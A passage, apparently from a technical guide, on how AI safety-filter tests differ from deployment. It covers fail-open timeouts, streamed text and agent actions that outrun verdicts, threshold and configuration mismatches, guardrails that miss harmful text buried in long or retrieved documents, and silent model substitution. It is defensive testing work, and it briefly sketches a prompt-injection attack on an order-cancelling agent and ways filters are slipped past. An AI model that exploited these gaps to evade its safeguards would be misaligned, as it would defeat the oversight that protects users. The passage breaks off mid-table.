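Engineers had simulated many complete flights on the ground with much of the real equipment connected, but they used software modules to simulate the output of the two inertial units. They had planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals, but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. The test facility also couldn't generate signals precise enough for the navigation software, and it ran on a 6-millisecond cycle while the units ran on a 1-millisecond cycle. Finally, the engineers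 wanted to simulate failures, which they could do only with a model. Trenk and Bly make the same argument for stubs.

The Inquiry Board accepted all of these arguments as technically valid but still judged the decision risky, because a system test also has to show that the parts work together. It would have preferred a less precise simulation that included the real units. The earlier tests of the units on their own hadn't covered the problem because they didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory. Only the system tests used that trajectory, and they left out the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

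A company can end up in the same position with a safety filter if one team measures the classifier's catch rate on a set of messages and another tests the application with stubs. Both teams may get good results, although neither has examined what the application does with the real classifier's output when something goes wrong.

The Board recommended system tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible, fed with realistic data.

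### CrowdStrike: test data that avoided the fault

Tests need realistic data even when they use the real component. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers and caused a widespread outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through several layers of testing.

CrowdStrike's software runs on each customer's computer and compares activity there with detection rules, which are updated frequently. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the software's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the software then didn't need to read a 21st value.

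The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases. An employee had chosen the data by hand, and every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's stress test, which used a rule that matched any possible value, also passed. The first rules released to customers had wildcards in the same field, so several releases succeeded without revealing the problem.

One of the two rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so the software tried to read a 21st value from the list of 20. Because part of the software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

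Before the release, a program called the Content Validator had checked and approved the new rules. It assumed that the software would supply 21 values because the written definition listed 21 fields. The Validator had the same weakness as a stub, because it relied on a description of the real component, and that description was wrong.

A filter test can miss a fault in much the same way, even if it calls the live service. Suppose an application reads separate verdicts for violence and self-harm, and a bug makes it ignore the self-harm verdict. If every harmful message in the test set is violent, the application will block all of them and get a perfect score.

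After the outage, CrowdStrike added automated tests that put a specific pattern in each field of every rule type. It also made the software check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every new rule individually instead of relying on tests of its rule type. New rules now go to a small group of computers before wider release, so that a fault the tests miss affects fewer customers.

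## What happens when the filter runs out of time?

A filter can classify a text correctly but too late. Once the timeout has passed, the application or the provider's platform stops waiting and either lets the text through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). If the filter flags the text after that, the verdict has no effect. When the system has failed open, the filter's own log can therefore list a violation as caught even though the user has read the reply.

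Some products show text to the user, or let an AI agent act, before the filter has finished. Tests can hide both problems if they run against a service with little traffic, wait longer than the product does, or retry after a failure.

### What Azure and Google do when a check can't finish

According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI completes a request without filtering if the filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time". The application receives status 200 and the model's reply. An error object in the `content_filter_results` field indicates the failure with the message "The contents are not filtered".

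In Microsoft's example, the unfiltered reply has the finish reason "length", which ordinary replies can also have. An application that reads only the status code and finish reason would detect a blocked reply but not a skipped check. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object as well.

An older Microsoft guide, *Content filtering*, spells the field's name `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Perhaps Microsoft only corrected the documentation, but code that looks for one spelling will miss the error if the service uses the other. Tests would not catch this mistake if their stub was copied from the same guide as the code, because both would use the same spelling.

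Microsoft's overview doesn't give the time limit or how often the filter exceeds it. To find out how often this happens, customers have to count the error objects in their own traffic.

Google Cloud sells a filter called Model Armor, which customers can connect to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), the company's service for running Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the filter and continues with the request if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that unscreened prompts or responses can get through in all three cases. It doesn't list a slow filter as a separate case, but a caller often can't tell a very slow service from an unreachable one.

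A region without Model Armor is a worse problem than a brief outage because it persists. If a team tests in a region that has Model Armor but deploys in one that doesn't, the platform skips the filter for every user even though it worked in every test. Google treats some other faults more strictly. A request fails with an error if the region lacks the customer's policy template, and in blocking mode the platform still reports permission and quota problems.

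Google doesn't describe any marker in the response that shows a check was skipped, and developers have to turn on a separate logging service to see the filter's results. An application probably can't tell from the response alone whether Model Armor cleared the text or never examined it.

Both services fail open in these situations, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if an action's review times out or becomes unavailable.

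### How load turns into skipped checks

A busy service answers slowly because requests queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a server that is busy half the time takes twice as long on average to respond as an idle one, and one that is busy 90% of the time takes ten times as long. A test that sends one message at a time to a quiet service measures almost none of this waiting.

Suppose an application gives its filter 1,000 milliseconds (ms) and fails open after that. Response times usually have a long tail, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones. Engineers often model them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It has two parameters: the median *m*, and sigma (σ), which measures the spread. The share of checks that take longer than a limit *L* is

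P(T > L) = 1 − Φ(ln(L/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In the quiet test environment, the median is 100 ms and sigma is 0.5. The value in the brackets is ln(10)/0.5, or 4.61, so about two checks in a million time out, and the service skips them. In deployment, at a busy hour, the median is 200 ms and sigma is 0.7. The value falls to ln(5)/0.7, or 2.30, and about 1.1% of checks time out, which is almost 11,000 in a million. The median has only doubled, but timeouts are about 5,000 times as common.

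Neither change alone has this effect. About 0.06% of checks would time out if only the median doubled, and about 0.05% would if only the spread grew.

A team that monitors only average response times could easily overlook the problem. Under load, the average rises from 113 ms to 256 ms, still far below the 1,000 ms limit. But the slowest 1% of checks take at least 1,019 ms under load, compared with at least 320 ms in the quiet environment. The limit would have seemed generous to someone who chose it from the quiet measurements.

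The lognormal curve is an assumption, and the smallest probabilities depend heavily on it. In a real system, one short network outage would cause far more than two timeouts in a million. The 1.1% figure depends less on this assumption because it isn't as far out in the tail.

If the application failed closed instead, it would refuse 1.1% of requests just because the filter timed out. That is nearly three times the 0.38% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues found limiting in an earlier version of Anthropic's filter. Raising the limit to 2,000 ms would cut timeouts to about 0.05%, but some users would wait up to a second longer for a reply.

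Heavy traffic can also exhaust a quota. Google Cloud's *Overview* of Model Armor's integrations gives a default limit of 1,200 requests a minute per project, after which the service returns error 429, "too many requests". An application that checks both the prompt and the reply uses two requests per exchange, so it reaches the limit at 600 exchanges a minute. A test suite that sends 100 messages a minute stays well below it. Google recommends setting the quota 20–30% above the expected peak and retrying after errors with increasingly long pauses.

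### What long time limits and retries hide

Testers may notice the difference in load and run their test against the busy service. The harness can still hide the timeouts:

| Service | How the caller waits | Share of checks that never finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,000 ms, one attempt | About 2 in a million |
| Busy | 1,000 ms, one attempt (as in the product) | About 1.1% |
| Busy | 30 seconds, one attempt | Less than 1 in a trillion |
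| Busy | 1,000 ms, up to three attempts | About 1 in a million, if attempts are independent |

A run of 1,000 messages on the busy service would produce about 11 timeouts with the product's own settings, but almost certainly none with a 30-second limit. With the longer limit, every slow check finishes and the harness scores its verdict like any other. The resulting catch rate fairly measures the classifier, but the product would have released about 1.1% of those messages before the verdict arrived.

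Automatic retries have a similar effect. If each of three attempts independently fails 1.1% of the time, all three fail about once in a million checks. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A long document that timed out once will probably time out again, and an overloaded service will probably still be overloaded half a second later. Retries therefore hide scattered timeouts better than persistent ones. They distort the test only if the product doesn't retry in the same way.

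Software teams have good reasons to give tests generous time limits and keep them short. In *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024) repeatedly ran about 750 tests of SAP HANA, a large commercial database, on unchanged code to find those that sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Timeouts caused 70% of these inconsistent failures. Developers usually responded by raising the limit or splitting a long test into shorter ones.

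SAP also reruns a failed test three times and generally accepts the new code if one rerun passes. Developers need some rule like this to get work done, because 99 out of 100 test runs before a code change contained at least one inconsistent failure. But if a fault made a test fail at random half the time, all four attempts would fail in only 6% of cases, and the faulty code would be accepted in the other 94%.

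The time limits in that study apply to whole tests, some of which last hours, not to a component inside the product. Raising such a limit doesn't necessarily change how long the test waits for a filter. The risk is greater when one setting controls both limits, or when the harness reruns any test in which the filter timed out.

Developers of AI benchmarks also raise limits on purpose. Terminal-Bench scores AI agents on long computer tasks. For version 4.0, released in 2026, its developers used a method from Anthropic's work that year on "infrastructure noise", the effect of time, processor and memory limits on agents' scores. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then picked a setting that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

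This work measures how many tasks an agent completes, not how safety filters perform. A generous time limit makes sense for testing what an agent can do, because a slow server would otherwise make the model look weak. But a filter in a live product must answer in time, so the same generous limit removes something the test should measure. Terminal-Bench's version rules would still suit filter tests well. Its developers treat a change in resources as a change to the benchmark, which requires them to run the agents again.

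Retries can also make a slow service slower. If an application tries a gateway up to three times, and the gateway tries the filter up to three times on each attempt, one user's message can produce nine calls to a filter that is already slow. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examines this effect using the code of 200 open-source Python projects and a simulation. In the simulation, standard retry policies cut the success rate by a quarter when failures were correlated, while policies that adapted the number of retries to conditions kept it at its baseline. A test harness that sends a few messages at a time would never create this extra load.

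### Timeout faults in cloud systems

Something like this happened at Amazon in 2015, when a server for its DynamoDB database was overloaded and requests to it timed out. The machines sending them kept retrying, which added to the load, and the service was down for five hours. *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2018) uses this outage to introduce a study of 156 timeout bugs in 11 widely used systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Spark.

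The most common cause was a badly chosen or misapplied time limit, which the researchers blame for 47% of the bugs (their detailed count of 65 would make it 42%). In another 31%, the software had no time limit where it needed one. Several of the individual bugs could occur just as easily around a safety filter:

- Hadoop had two default values for the same limit, 5,000 in a configuration file and 50,000 in the code. A test and a product that read different defaults would wait for different lengths of time.
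- In the Hadoop file system, developers had configured a limit correctly, but one function ignored it and used zero.
- HBase used one limit for several operations. It was too long for reading data and too short for deleting it. A filter that checks both one-line questions and long documents could have the same problem.
- An HBase client whose limit was the largest number the format allowed could hang for about 24 days.

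Timeout bugs were also hard to diagnose. In 60% of cases the system produced no error message, and in another 12% the message was misleading. In one of the misleading cases, a program waited a minute for a data transfer that sometimes took longer, then kept resending the request. The error engineers saw was about a limit on the number of threads.

Dai and colleagues searched bug trackers for the word "timeout" and kept the cases that developers had acted on. The sample can't show how common such bugs are, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed. None of the 11 systems they studied was an AI filter.

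Testing on ordinary data may not reveal that a time limit is too short. *TFix+* (He, Dai and Gu, 2021) describes a bug in which a Hadoop server had 60 seconds to send a file to its backup. This was enough in normal operation, but when the file grew very large or the network was congested, the transfer timed out, and so did every retry. He and colleagues conclude that the right limit depends on the environment and the workload. Their repair tool, which fixed 15 of the 16 bugs they tried it on, recommends a limit based on how long the function has taken in normal runs on the user's own system. A developer who measured in a quiet test environment instead would get the 1,000 ms limit of the earlier example.

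### Text that users see before the verdict

The filter's speed matters even without a timeout if the product streams its replies, showing them while the model is still writing. By default, Azure holds back each chunk until the filter has checked it. Customers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which sends the text at once and checks it afterwards. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream, but it only guarantees to do so within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text, so a short harmful answer can reach the user in full.

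Microsoft's older guide described this mode as a preview for customers with special approval. Microsoft's *Content streaming* lists it as generally available to all customers.

A sample in both guides shows the delay. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and Azure starts to send them. Azure then sends an annotation that rates characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, as safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A second message reports protected material in the same text, and the stream ends. By then Azure has already sent those 991 characters.

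An application that treated the first annotation as clearance would have been wrong, because another classifier hadn't finished. Azure reports how far the complete check has progressed in the `check_offset` field, which was still at 65 in this sample. In a second sample, with a harmless reply, the last annotation arrives after the message that marks the end of the text, so a test harness or product that stops reading there would miss a late verdict.

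A harness that records only whether Azure stopped the reply would give both modes the same score on the lyrics request, even though the user never sees the chunk containing the violation in the default mode and may see all of it in the asynchronous mode. A harness that doesn't stream replies tests neither mode.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools or creative writing assistants, if the application can remove text it has already displayed. Removing the text helps somewhat when a user has glimpsed an insult, but it does little when a user wanted the forbidden instructions and saved them as they arrived.

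Amazon's AI platform, Bedrock, offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that the default mode scans each chunk before sending it, while the asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. AWS gives no maximum delay comparable to Azure's 1,000 characters. The asynchronous mode also doesn't support masking, which replaces sensitive details such as phone numbers. Masking could therefore work in a test that uses the default mode, while users of a product in asynchronous mode would still see the numbers.

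Google's integration between Model Armor and Agent Platform covers only non-streaming calls to Gemini models. A successful test of that integration therefore doesn't show whether the filter works in a product that streams.

### Agents that act before the block arrives

Late verdicts are more serious for AI agents, which can send messages, change files or spend money. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, by default starts input checks at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools when a check triggers. Developers can set `runInParallel` to false to make the agent wait for the verdict.

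Suppose a shop's agent can cancel orders, and somebody sends it a message designed to make it cancel another customer's order. The agent needs 600 ms to read the message and call the cancellation tool. The input check detects the attack and raises an exception, which stops the agent, but if the check takes longer than 600 ms, the agent has already cancelled the order.

With the response times from the earlier example, the check would take longer than 600 ms in about 0.02% of cases on the quiet service and about 6% on the busy one. Most of these late checks would still finish within the 1,000 ms limit, so a count of timeouts would not include them. A harness that only waited for the exception would not detect them either, because the exception arrives either way. To find the fault, the test would have to record whether the agent had called the tool.

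Waiting for every input check would prevent this, but on the busy service it would add a median of 200 ms to each request. OpenAI recommends waiting when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel checks when speed matters more. Developers can also keep the input check in parallel and give the cancellation tool its own check, which runs before the tool does. These tool checks work only for functions that developers define through the SDK's tool interface, not for its built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer or editing files. For sensitive actions such as shell commands, OpenAI suggests pausing the agent until a person approves.

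## Does the test give the filter the same inputs and settings as the product?

A filter can protect users less well than its test score suggests when the test gives it different text than the product does, or runs it with different settings. The filter still finishes every check on time and without an error, so engineers won't find an exception or a timeout in the log.

### Thresholds and switches

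The simplest difference is the threshold. For text models on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft sets the default to "medium" in all four main categories, so the filter blocks content that it rates medium or high and lets low-rated content through. Customers can make the filter stricter or looser. If a team has 100 harmful test messages, and the classifier rates 20 of them low, 30 medium and 50 high, the catch rate depends entirely on the setting:

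| Setting | Messages blocked out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Low and above | 100 |
| Medium and above (default) | 80 |
| High only | 50 |

Microsoft suggests confirming that the filter works by sending one prompt that exceeds a configured threshold. If that prompt is rated high, the check won't reveal which setting is active, because all three settings block it. Testers need prompts rated low or medium to distinguish the settings.

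Defaults also vary between Microsoft's services. The default filter threshold for image-generation models on Azure OpenAI is medium. For image models deployed from Microsoft's model catalogue as "serverless" deployments, it is low, which is stricter. A team that tests on one service and launches on the other with default settings therefore gets a different filter.

Some checks are off unless the customer turns them on. The default list for text models includes a check for jailbreaks but none for indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in a document the model will read. Customers can add one, and they choose whether the filter blocks or only annotates each kind of attack. In a sample response from Microsoft's guide, the jailbreak result has `detected` set to true and `filtered` set to false, which means the filter found the attack but let it through. A test harness that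 read only `detected` would count this as a success.

Similarly, a feature called Spotlighting encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. It is off by default, and Microsoft lists it as available for models but not for agents. A team could test a model with Spotlighting, build an agent on that model, and lose the protection. Specialist testers have trouble with settings too. A configuration problem affected a safeguard test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

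### Why tests with fixed settings miss bad ones

Suppose a developer at the investment firm raises the jailbreak check's threshold from 70% to 99% during a demonstration, to avoid false alarms, and forgets to lower it again. The configuration file is still valid, and the firm's unit test still passes because it sets its own threshold of 70% and its ready-made answer has 90% confidence. The deployed check would ignore the same answer because 90% is below its 99% threshold.

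Test suites often contain fixed values like this or rely on the software's defaults. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes "ctests", which reuse such tests with the settings that a company actually deploys. The paper's tools intercept the function that reads the configuration, so that an existing test runs with the production values. Some tests fail on valid values because their writers assumed a particular one. To find these, the tools run each test with several valid values and then exclude any setting for which the test needs a particular value.

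The researchers generated 7,974 ctests from the existing test suites of five cloud systems and ran them on 64 configuration changes that had caused real failures. The ctests detected 62 of the 64 (96.9%). The original tests came from the same software versions in which users had reported the failures, so the developers already had most of what they needed to prevent the failures.

In one case, an administrator of the HBase database changed a setting from 0.1 to 2. The value should have been between 0 and 1, but HBase didn't check, and performance suffered. An existing HBase test failed as soon as it ran with the new value. In another case, an administrator turned on Hadoop's authorization feature. This activated code with an unnoticed bug, and the failure appeared only later, when someone refreshed a queue. Turning on the feature was a legitimate choice, so a tool that examines only the configuration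 file would find nothing wrong with the change.

Sun and colleagues also checked 92 configuration files from publicly available software packages and found 10 misconfigurations in 7 of them. Generating the ctests exposed 14 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 12 of them.

The method excludes any setting that a test assigns explicitly, so it would not have covered the firm's 70% threshold unless a developer first rewrote the test to read the threshold from the deployed file. A ctest also detects only what the original test was written to check. Most software tests either pass or fail, but a threshold that is slightly too high only lowers the catch rate, which a team can measure only with labelled messages. The 96.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many bad filter settings the method would find.

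### Single messages and conversations

A test can use the product's settings but still give the filter different text, such as messages in another language. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a score from English messages may not apply to users who write in Polish.

Conversations are harder to reproduce than single messages. An attacker may begin with harmless remarks and make the forbidden request several messages later. OpenAI's evaluation tool for its Guardrails library accepts whole conversations for the jailbreak and prompt-injection checks. By default, it analyses each conversation in a single pass. The `--multi-turn` option makes it analyse the conversation turn by turn, which is closer to a live chat, where the filter has to check each message before the later ones exist.

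Running the filter once on a finished conversation can show that it recognises a completed attack, but not when it would have done so. If the model gives away dangerous information in its fourth reply and the attack becomes obvious only in the user's sixth message, the filter can pass the test even though it would act too late in the product. A single pass can also understate the false alarm rate. If each check wrongly flags a harmless conversation 1% of the time, and these errors are independent, a filter that checks every turn has a 9.6% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a ten-turn chat, compared with 1% in the single-pass test.

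According to Microsoft, Azure's filter checks the latest user message in a chat request for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a test harness pastes an entire conversation into one user message, the filter checks all of it. When a product sends the same conversation as separate messages, the filter checks only the last one, having checked the earlier ones when they were new. The filter could therefore catch a request in the test but miss it in the product if the request is harmful only when the messages are read together.

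Some commercial test suites contain few multi-turn conversations. The guide AI Security Gateway's *Guardrails Evaluation* describes a product with more than 70 built-in tests, three of which cover attacks that escalate over several turns. Testers can run the suite against a complete application or send the prompts directly to a filtering service. The direct route is quicker but, according to the guide, tests the service in isolation. The direct route also counts any block as correct, whatever the reason.

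### Documents that the filter has to recognise

Many products look up information before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the user's question. The filter may then need to distinguish the user's words from somebody else's.

For Azure to check an email or web page for indirect attacks, the developer has to put it between a pair of "documents" tags in the prompt. The check then looks for hidden instructions inside the tags. Microsoft's older guide states that the check "Requires document embedding and formatting". According to the newer guide to the attack checks, the filter can also scan the responses of an agent's tools.

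A test harness written from Microsoft's examples will include the tags that mark text as a document. If the product's developers join an email to the user's question without those tags, the filter receives both as an ordinary user message. The test and the product have the same check turned on, and neither reports an error.

Microsoft also tells developers to escape the document's text, which means replacing line breaks and accented letters with codes, so that the filter can parse it. Escaping doesn't change a single line of plain English, so a team that tests only with such text could skip this step and still pass every test. The filter might then fail to parse a real email with an accented name and several paragraphs.

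A filter for agents may also need information about the situation in which an action takes place. The same command to delete a folder can be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a live server. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compares three guardrails that examine only the proposed action, a design it describes as common, with a language model that also receives a full description of the situation. A team that tests a filter with that description but deploys a cheaper, action-only one has tested a different filter from the one in its product.

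### How harmless documents change a verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how five models behave as filters when they receive retrieved documents along with the text they should judge. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta built as safety filters. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general models that the researchers prompted to act as filters.

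The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. They ran every filter on each question twice, once alone and once with the passages. To test output checks, they collected 54,179 replies from eight language models and ran the filters on each unchanged reply with and without the passages. They called a change of verdict between the two runs a "flip".

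| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five filters | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% on average | 64% of 150 that the researchers labelled by hand |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input filter. Adding the passages changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful questions, and in about 90% of those cases it missed a question it had caught without them. Its catch rate was therefore about 19 percentage points lower with the passages.

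A single passage caused most of the flips, and adding more, up to ten, made little difference for most filters. Unrelated passages also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer. On 1,569 harmless questions, most flips corrected a mistake. The filters had wrongly flagged the question, then judged it safe once the Wikipedia text was added. The researchers suggest that filters associate encyclopedic writing with safe content, so adding it pushes every verdict towards "safe".

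Two attempted remedies helped only slightly. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason reduced flips by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model often reached its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A product that fails open would let the content through unchecked in those cases.

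These results apply only to products that show the retrieved documents to the filter. Many products send it only the user's question, which She and colleagues treat as normal. Their experiment still shows that a team can't measure a filter's catch rate on questions alone and assume the same rate after adding documents.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, later found a much larger effect in the same direction. They hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, counting a model's strict and loose modes separately. The catch rate fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe text that the filters correctly passed hardly changed.

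| Filter | Catch rate at about 250 words | At about 1,000 words | At about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 69% |

To test whether length itself caused the drop, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. The catch rate fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when they used harmless text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the harmful part became a smaller share of the whole. Measurements inside six of the models supported this, showing that attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five.

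The two studies got different results on whether the amount of added text matters. She and colleagues found that extra documents mattered little, but they used at most ten passages and placed them in a template alongside the question. Chen and colleagues buried the harmful text in much longer material. Either the length or the template might explain the different results.

Chen and colleagues also found that splitting a long text into pieces and checking each piece recovered part of the loss. A filter's catch rate on long text therefore depends on the splitting code, which doesn't run on short test messages.

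At the longest length tested, nearly 40% of WildGuard's answers were unreadable. These counted as mistakes in the test, but a product might treat them as "no violation found".

### The developer interface and the consumer app

A company's public app often puts different instructions and filters around a model than its API does. In early 2024 this led to a dispute over election information. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, asked more than 40 election officials and other experts to rate how five models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral) answered voters' questions. The experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

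The testers had used the models' APIs. Meta replied that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would use its Meta AI assistant instead. Meta said that when it put the same questions to that assistant, most answers directed people to official election sources. A Meta spokesman called the testers' findings "meaningless" because they didn't match what people would normally experience. Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot would answer. A test through the API could miss that restriction.

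Meta was right that an API test doesn't measure its app. But other companies build public products on the same APIs, and their users don't automatically get the safeguards that Meta adds to its assistant. The test was informative about those products, at least where the developers hadn't added their own protections. Meta's reply also had a weakness, because outsiders had only the company's account of how its assistant had answered. The dispute was more about accuracy than filtering, but an API test would also miss a filter that exists only in the app.

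### Is it still the same system a month later?

Even if a team tests exactly what it deploys, the provider can change the system afterwards. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that safety filters, hidden instructions and other settings can change while the model's public name stays the same.

OpenAI returned a "fingerprint" with some API responses to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months in 2026, researchers collected 69,600 responses from six model names, always using the same prompt, account and settings. Each name's responses carried between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint appeared in more than 19% of them. Fingerprints also varied for dated versions, which customers choose because they expect them to stay fixed.

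Changes in the fingerprint mean that customers can't use it to confirm that they are still using the system they tested. They don't prove that the filters changed, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and many of the changes may have involved only hardware.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same channel a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The study measured bias, not filtering, but it shows that a test result can go out of date within a year.

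Customers can test for such changes statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the service, collects several answers to each, and counts how many positions in two answers contain the same character or word fragment. With S as the average number of matches, the distance between the two systems is

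D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

If two answers from the same system match in 12 positions on average, and answers from different systems match in 8, then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8), or 8. If both systems run the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether a high D could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often D is at least as high.

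In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models in a median of 77% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show why a service differed. The provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in the settings, for example. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed, as the paper discloses.

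Later methods mostly try to make such audits cheaper or harder to evade. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from answers of a single token, the smallest unit of text that a model produces. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims for low-cost monitoring and includes altered system prompts among the changes a service may undergo. But a detected difference doesn't always matter in practice. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its audit results and accuracy on a difficult science test.

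Differences can be large when customers buy access through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. In safety tests, some had harmfulness scores well below those of the official service, and others had scores nearly twice as high. The paper also found such resellers' addresses in the code behind 187 academic papers, so some published safety results may describe a different model from the one named.

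All these methods test models that write text. Comparing two versions of a filter is easier because a tester can send both the same messages and compare the verdicts. If the versions disagree on 1% of messages, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. But the tester needs to have saved the old version's verdicts, since the provider may no longer offer that version.

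### Uber in Tempe: a safety feature that was switched off

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driven by a computer hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, which Volvo sold with automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for that system to switch off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report gives the engineering reasons. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Uber relied on its own software and a human operator instead. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone.

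Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo's test results for the XC90 may have been accurate, but they didn't apply to a car with that system switched off.

The Board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo system deliberately, but not to deceive anyone. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

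Similarly, a software company might add its own filter to a model and turn off the provider's built-in one so that the two don't conflict. The provider's published catch rate would then no longer apply to the product.

### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, but the company had designed them to do so. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice, the engine software used the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

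Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. Regulators kept testing and asking questions, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

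*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of similar behaviour in AI services, where a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send them to the genuine model while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one. Its method therefore needs only one answer per prompt, which makes the audit harder to spot. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also treats undisclosed model substitution as a problem for auditors.

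All of the filter differences described above can arise without any intent to cheat. A forgotten threshold or a missing document tag produces the same kind of gap between test and deployment as cheating would, so the size of the gap can't be used to infer intent. Volkswagen at first claimed a technical fault, and the road measurements of its cars were compatible with that claim. It was ruled out only by the workings of the software and the company's own admission.

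## How does a harness turn failed checks into a score, and how wrong can the score be?

A harness can send a filter exactly what the product would send and still report a misleading score. A check can end in a block, an approval, an error or a timeout, but a miss rate (the share of policy-breaking content that gets past the filter) allows only two results, caught and missed. Someone has to decide how to count the errors and timeouts, and often it was the programmer who wrote the harness's default settings.

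### One test run, three miss rates

Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a filter. The filter blocks 940 and judges 20 to be safe. The other 40 checks time out, and the application lets those prompts through. These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.

The miss rate depends on what the harness does with the 40:

| Rule for the 40 unfinished checks | Calculation | Miss rate | What the result describes |
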